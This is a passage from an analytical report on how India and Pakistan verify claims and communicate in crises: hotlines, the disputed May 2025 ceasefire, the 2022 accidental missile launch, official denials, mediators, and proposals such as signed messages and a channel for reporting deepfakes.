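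A reverse image search is less useful for a wholly AI-generated scene, because there may be no original to find. AI's share of BOOM's fact-checks has been rising, so this problem is likely to grow. Someone in Rawalpindi could visit the supposedly ruined stadium, but a picture of a missile base would be much harder to check in person.

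## Hotlines, official statements and mediators

Outsiders cannot easily check a picture of a Pakistani missile base, but India's head of military operations can telephone his Pakistani counterpart and ask about it. A call between the two offices stopped the fighting on 10 May 2025. India apparently did not use the same line to explain after it accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan in 2022.

### The channels and their limits

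India and Pakistan set up a hotline between their Directors General of Military Operations (DGMOs) after the 1971 war and modelled it on the Moscow-Washington hotline, according to Business Today's *Inside the India-Pakistan DGMO hotline* (2025). It operates around the clock. Open's *The All-Weather Hotline* reports that the two offices also hold a call every Tuesday at 10 a.m. and have kept up these calls through periods of high tension.

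The hotline has worked well for practical arrangements between the armies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Resilient Nuclear Crisis Communications* (2024) describes how officers used it to coordinate Pakistan's withdrawal from Indian territory at the end of the Kargil War, once political leaders had decided on it. They used it again on 23 October 2011, when an Indian army helicopter strayed across the Line of Control, and Pakistan let the crew fly home within hours.

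In June 2004 the two governments agreed to upgrade and secure the DGMO hotline (PTI, *Text of India, Pakistan joint statement*, 2004). They also agreed to create a line between their foreign secretaries, the civil servants who run the two foreign ministries, to "prevent misunderstandings and reduce risks relevant to nuclear issues" (quoted in Kohlmeier, *India, Pakistan Hold Nuclear Talks*, 2004). There seems to be no public record of anyone using the foreign secretaries' line in a crisis.

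| Channel | Who uses it | Subject | What identifies the sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGMO hotline | The two operations chiefs and their staffs | Firing, troop movements, ceasefires | A dedicated line between two known offices |
| Foreign secretaries' line | The heads of the foreign ministries | Misunderstandings and nuclear risks | A dedicated line between two known offices |
| Lists of nuclear sites | Diplomats, every 1 January | Places that neither country may attack | Delivery through official diplomatic channels |
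| Notice of missile tests | Foreign ministries and high commissions | Ballistic missile tests, at least three days ahead | A set format, sent through diplomats |

Neither India nor Pakistan has published its procedure for identifying a caller. A dedicated line gives some protection because an outsider cannot dial in as the man who rang President Zardari in 2008 did. The Tuesday calls also let each office notice a fault or an unfamiliar officer. But recognising a voice is much weaker protection now that AI can imitate one. The Moscow–Washington line has always carried written messages rather than speech, which avoids that problem and gives translators time to work.

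India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations. Under that agreement, they have exchanged lists of the sites every January since 1992, including in January 2026, less than eight months after the fighting. The lists are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether a particular site is on them.

India's government told Parliament that the 2005 agreement on missile tests was meant to produce "predictability and transparency of intent". It could also help officers interpret a misleading video. If Pakistan has announced a test for Thursday, an Indian officer who sees footage of a launch that day has an innocent explanation for it. The agreement does not cover cruise missiles, which both countries have.

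### Who asked for the ceasefire

India's foreign ministry has given the most precise timetable for 10 May. Its spokesman, Randhir Jaiswal, said that at 12:37 p.m. Indian time Pakistan's high commission requested a call, and that Pakistan could not at first connect the hotline for technical reasons. The two countries' directors general of military operations spoke almost three hours after the request, at 3:35 p.m., as The Wire reported, and agreed to stop firing at 5 p.m.

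Other Indian officials put the first approach earlier. Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, India's DGMO, said he received a hotline message that morning asking whether he was willing to talk, according to NDTV's *'Received A Message From Pak'*. The Week's *Exclusive Interview/ General Anil Chauhan, chief of defence staff* (2026) says Pakistan had picked up the phone by 9:15 a.m. Pakistan may have tried several times, or the officials may remember the day differently.

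The delay mattered because the two sides were still attacking each other, and a request for talks does not oblige either side to stop. According to the news site Brut, Chauhan, by then retired, discussed in August 2026 why India had gone ahead with a strike on Sargodha, the site of a major Pakistani air base, after Pakistan sought talks.

Pakistan's military denies that it asked for a ceasefire. Its spokesman, General Chaudhry, said that India made the request on the night of its first strikes, and that Pakistan said it would reply only after it had retaliated, according to Dawn. Ghai described a very similar exchange. He said that when he contacted his counterpart right after those strikes, Pakistan "brusquely turned down" the request and warned of a severe response, according to the Free Press Journal.

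The two accounts are consistent if there were two approaches, an Indian one on 7 May and a Pakistani one on 10 May. Each government presents the other's approach as a request for a ceasefire and plays down its own. This reading is likely but not certain, because Kimball and Liang quote a version of Chaudhry's remarks that puts the Indian request a day or two later.

The DGMOs had avoided such an argument in February 2021, when they renewed an earlier ceasefire along the Line of Control. They talked on the hotline and then issued a joint statement, DW reported. That ceasefire largely held until 2025, while others had failed almost immediately, according to a United States Institute of Peace study (USIP, 2024). In May 2025 the two governments announced the halt separately, after President Trump had already announced it.

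### Whether the United States brokered it

Rubio (2025), in *Announcing A U.S.-Brokered Ceasefire Between India And Pakistan*, wrote that he and Vice President J.D. Vance had spent 48 hours talking to leaders on both sides, and that the two countries had agreed to start talks on a broad set of issues at a neutral site. According to Dawn, India's information ministry said the same day that there was no decision to hold talks on any other issue at any other place.

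India denies that the United States brokered an end to its fighting with Pakistan. Modi told Trump in June 2025 that nobody had proposed American mediation at any level and that the armed forces had arranged this through their existing channels, according to the Consulate General of India, San Francisco's *English Translation of Foreign Secretary's statement on the telephone conversation* (2025). India has long insisted that its disputes with Pakistan are for the two countries alone to settle.

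India does not deny that it was talking to Washington. Indian sources listed four calls with American officials between 8 and 10 May. Jaiswal said India had told other governments that it would stop firing if Pakistan did, and that it was natural for them to pass this on. FOX6's *India, Pakistan agree to ceasefire deal, Trump says* reports that Rubio called Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, after speaking to New Delhi, and that Dar said Pakistan would consider stopping if India did. A large part of a mediator's job is carrying conditions between governments that are barely speaking. The United States probably helped make both sides willing to stop, and the DGMOs then fixed the time and terms.

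Trump claims he used trade to end the fighting, but India says trade never came up in the calls. Trump was also the first to announce the ceasefire, and Hindustan Times' *‘It didn’t leak from us’* (2026) reports that Chauhan, in trying to explain this, hinted that Pakistan may have leaked the details. But Rubio had been speaking to both governments that day, so Washington could have learned of the agreement without a leak.

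The hotline remained useful after the ceasefire. India used it on 11 May to complain of violations, according to The Week's *Hotline message sent to Pak DGMO highlighting violation of May 10 understanding* (2025). By 16 May India and Pakistan had agreed on a phased de-escalation and each had returned a border guard, according to Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025).

### The missile that India fired by accident

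At about 6:43 p.m. Pakistani time on 9 March 2022, Pakistan's air force detected an object flying at more than twice the speed of sound over northern India. It crossed into Pakistan three minutes later and crashed near the town of Mian Channu at 6:50. The object was almost certainly a BrahMos cruise missile, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar*. It had no warhead and hurt nobody.

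Pakistan's military announced the incident the next evening. India did not admit it publicly until 11 March, when it blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance (DW, *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan*, 2022). Indian officials later blamed human error.

The two sides disagree about whether India had already told Pakistan privately about the missile launch. Pakistani officials said that no message came by hotline. Bloomberg's *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022) cites unnamed people who also said India did not use the line between the top army commanders, and that Indian air force officials were busy shutting down missile systems to prevent another launch. ThePrint's *Missile accidentally fired ‘during inspection’ at secret IAF base, Pakistan ‘didn’t track’* cites unnamed Indian sources who said India had informed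 Pakistan long before its press conference, but refused to say when or at what level.

CASS, a think tank in Islamabad, pointed out that India's official statements did not mention any such warning. CASS is hardly neutral, but its point is a good one, because India was being criticised for its silence and had every reason to publicise a prompt call if it had made one. In parliament on 15 March, the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, expressed regret and promised to review procedures. Dawn's *India says reviewing procedures after missile accidentally fired into Pakistan* (2022) does not report him saying that India had used a hotline. India most likely did not use one, though it may have told somebody in Pakistan in another way.

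The silence was dangerous. Pakistan prepared to fire a similar missile at India, according to Bloomberg's sources, but held back because its first assessment suggested something was wrong. According to Indian media reports cited by the Federation of American Scientists, Pakistan grounded all aircraft for nearly six hours and kept frontline air bases on alert until 14 March.

A call could not have reached Pakistan's commanders before the missile landed, because the flight lasted less than seven minutes, but it could have shortened the uncertainty afterwards. Pakistan might have suspected a lie, since a government that had attacked on purpose could also claim it was an accident. But India could have said where the missile came from, that it was the only one launched and that it was unarmed, and Pakistan could have checked these claims against its radar records and the wreckage.

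A year before the accident, the DGMOs had promised to use the hotline to "resolve any unforeseen situation or misunderstanding". The accident led to no new agreement, and the Stimson Center (2024) argues that India saw little to gain from one. Giving notice of cruise missile tests would have looked like accepting Pakistan's criticism, and might have implied that India's cruise missiles had a nuclear role. A requirement to give three days' notice of tests would not have covered an accidental launch anyway.

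Other rivals have also failed to use their lines. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the American defence secretary tried to telephone China's defence minister, who declined the call. China had cut off several military channels in August 2022 and restored them only after the two presidents met in November 2023. By August 2021, India and China had six hotlines between local commanders along their disputed border. These can help settle an argument over a patrol, but a local commander cannot speak for their government or explain a missile launch elsewhere.

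### A genuine caller with a false story

On 23 October 2022 Russia's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, telephoned his American, British, French and Turkish counterparts and told them that Ukraine was planning to use a "dirty bomb". Three days later he repeated the claim to the defence ministers of India and China. The claim was false, but the caller really was Shoigu, so no password or voice test could have exposed it.

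The United States, Britain and France publicly rejected the claim within a day. They already distrusted Russia, had their own intelligence about Ukraine, and feared that Russia was preparing an excuse to escalate. Ukraine invited the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect the places Russia had named. On 3 November the agency said its inspectors had found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity at three sites. Russia's foreign ministry had also published a photograph as evidence. Slovenia's government identified it as an old picture of smoke detectors from the country's radioactive waste agency.

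India's position was different because it had friendly relations with Russia and was not involved in the war. Rajnath Singh did not publicly endorse or reject the accusation, but told Shoigu that neither side should use nuclear or radiological weapons. A government that cannot check a claim can respond this way without committing itself to a view of the facts.

In South Asia, a false claim over a hotline could be hard to check. If a Pakistani general told his Indian counterpart that militants had stolen a weapon, or an Indian general said that a missile launch was an accident, the listener might have no inspectors to send and only minutes to decide. The regular Tuesday calls help a little, because if an officer lies about small matters, his counterpart will not believe him about large ones. That gives both sides a reason to tell the truth, but a government might accept the loss of trust if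 it thought war was about to start.

### When official statements help

Official denials are most credible when they disappoint a government's own supporters. In May 2025, Pakistani social media users were celebrating the supposed capture of an Indian pilot, but General Chaudhry told reporters that "Pakistan has no Indian pilot in its custody", according to Nukta, a Pakistani news site. Pakistan had much less reason than India to deny the capture falsely. Chaudhry made the denial only after the fighting had stopped.

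Physical evidence is more convincing than a bare denial. Pakistan claimed to have destroyed part of an S-400, a Russian-made air defence system, at India's Adampur air base. On 13 May Modi visited the base and gave a speech with an S-400 launcher behind him. That disproved the more extreme claims about Adampur, although one intact launcher does not prove that Pakistan damaged nothing there. Showing evidence also gives the enemy information, so governments often wait until the fighting is over.

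Each government also runs a fact-checking unit, and both units mainly correct falsehoods that hurt their own side. Alt News found that India's unit rarely corrected Indian news outlets during the conflict. In 2023 the Indian government issued a rule to give such a unit legal force. Platforms would have risked losing their legal protection if they kept posts about the government's own business that the unit had labelled false. The Bombay High Court struck the rule down in September 2024, partly because it would have let the government judge claims about itself. The existing unit can still publish corrections but cannot enforce them.

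Rebuttals also take up the time of people running a war. Chauhan said the armed forces spent about 15% of their operational time countering false claims, according to Clarion India's *After Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri, Trolls Target CDS Gen Anil Chauhan*. Such a share is hard to measure, but even a much smaller one would be a serious distraction during four days of fighting.

Governments are inconsistent about what counts as evidence. On 9 May 2025 Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs complained that India was giving weight to "anonymous and dubious social media posts" about the Pahalgam attack. Two days earlier, Pakistan's defence minister had cited Indian social media as evidence of downed jets.

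The worst problem is that an official denial may be wrong. On 12 May 2025 an Indian air marshal denied that India had hit the nuclear-linked site at Kirana Hills, but in August 2026 Chauhan said that an Indian weapon had hit it by accident. According to Mathrubhumi (2026), he explained that India had sent loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target) to hunt for radars around Sargodha, and that they ran out of fuel and came down on the hills.

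The air marshal may not have known about the stray weapon when he spoke. Nothing in Chauhan's account supports the forged letter about a radiation leak, which the atomic agency contradicted at the time. But the people who believed that India had struck the site were right, despite the official denial, and they may be less willing to believe the next denial even if it is true.

The Caravan's *A former chief of defence staff’s porous account of Operation Sindoor* (2026) argues that Chauhan's version passes off a mistake as a controlled success and shows how easily the conflict could have escalated. The concern is fair, because hotlines exist to report events like a weapon going astray near a nuclear site. If India knew at the time that this had happened, there is no public evidence that it sent such a message.

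### Mediators as a source of facts

An outside government that both sides trust can check claims that neither would accept from the other. In 1990, when India and Pakistan each feared the other was preparing to attack, American military attachés visited border areas in both countries. They found no preparations for an offensive, and Washington used their reports to reassure both governments. This kind of help suits a slow crisis, in which the main question is whether an army is massing. In the faster crisis of 2019, the American count of Pakistan's F-16s, which contradicted India's claim to have shot one down, did not reach the press until about five weeks after the air battle.

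In May 2025 the United States passed on a warning as well as reassurance. On the night of 9 May Vance told Modi that Pakistan might launch a major attack. Modi replied that India would respond even more strongly. Within hours the two countries were bombing each other's air bases, and each said it was retaliating.

Vance's warning was broadly right about the danger. Nobody has published evidence that the warning caused India's strikes, and the Indian statement describes them as a response to an actual Pakistani attack. Still, a warning from an American vice president carries far more weight than a post on X, so if the United States had relied on a forged intercept or a planted document, it could have made the error more credible by passing it on to Modi.

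A mediator can reduce this risk by saying how it knows something and how sure it is. A listener learns much more from "our satellites show aircraft being fuelled" than from "an attack may be coming". Intelligence agencies dislike revealing such details because doing so can expose sources. Mediators can also compare their information, but two may be relying on the same false report, so their agreement is reassuring only if they have separate evidence.

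A neutral mediator may be harder to find in the next crisis. Saudi Arabia sent a minister to both capitals during the 2025 fighting, but signed a mutual defence agreement with Pakistan that September. Turkey joined the arrangement in August 2026, and the three countries declared that they would treat an attack on one as an attack on all, according to The Wire (2026). India would have good reason to doubt Saudi or Turkish assurances about Pakistani intentions. The United States still talks to both sides, but its public claim to have brokered the 2025 ceasefire has made it politically difficult for India to accept American help openly.

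### Proposals for safer communication

By late 2026 neither India nor Pakistan had announced that it would adopt any of the measures below.

The most developed proposal is CATALINK, from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organisation. Nuclear-armed governments could use this secure international system in a crisis to send short written messages by several routes, so that the failure of one route would not cut off communication. Pakistan's trouble connecting the hotline on 10 May is a small example of the problem CATALINK is meant to solve.

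Authentication on such a system could work much like a provenance record:

1. Each government keeps a private key inside a protected device and gives the other the matching public key in advance.
2. The sender's device signs each message, including the time and a serial number.
3. The receiver's device checks the signature and rejects altered messages and repeats of old ones.
4. If the message is alarming, the receiver sends a question back, or confirms it through the other country's high commission.

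Diplomats could hand over new keys on 1 January along with the lists of nuclear sites. This system would defeat a cloned voice, because the receiver would check the key, not the voice. It would not expose a lie by the person who holds the key, and a stolen device would be worse than none, because the receiver would trust it. The system also has to be the only accepted route for a threat or an offer. Pakistan had a sound procedure for verifying calls in 2008, but staff put the caller through without following it.

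A second idea is a shared channel for reporting suspected deepfakes. If a recording appeared in which Pakistan's army chief ordered a missile strike, the Pakistani DGMO could tell his Indian counterpart within minutes that it was false and invite him to check that no launchers were moving. The existing hotline could carry this message without new equipment, although the DGMOs would have to agree on which fakes warrant a call. Fakes about attacks, launches, coups and surrenders would qualify, but most of what circulated in May 2025 would not.

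A channel for reporting deepfakes would work best for forged threats, because neither government wants to start a war by mistake. It would do little about forged admissions of defeat, which the other side may be happy to leave uncorrected. A government embarrassed by a genuine recording could also report it as a deepfake and benefit from the doubt this creates (the "liar's dividend"), so such claims should count only as a reason to look for other evidence.

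A third possibility is an agreement not to imitate each other's leaders, commanders or official accounts. *Deepfakes and International Conflict*, a 2023 Brookings report by Daniel Byman and colleagues, proposed that democratic governments set up their own formal process to weigh the risks before using a deepfake. An agreement between rivals would be harder to enforce, because it can be hard to tell who broke it. Nobody has established who made the fake Chaudhry video, whereas everyone would know if India bombed a Pakistani reactor. The agreement also would not bind partisans or third parties.

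A promise by both governments not to fake each other's military orders might still be worth having. If both mostly kept it, a fake order from a general would more probably be someone else's work, and leaders would have a reason to pause before blaming each other. The danger is that one government breaks the promise once the other has come to rely on it.

In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans and not AI should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the closest that rival nuclear powers have come to an agreement on synthetic media, but it doesn't cover the risk that a deepfake leads a leader to order a strike, because a human would still be making the decision.

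*What's Driving India-Pakistan's Track-II Talks After Operation Sindoor* (Singh, 2026) reports that unofficial talks between India and Pakistan had resumed by June 2026. Participants can work out a call-back procedure or a list of forgeries worth reporting, but only the two governments can put either into use. A promise to report accidental launches on the existing hotline would be the easiest place to start, since it needs no new technology and the DGMOs in effect made that promise in 2021.
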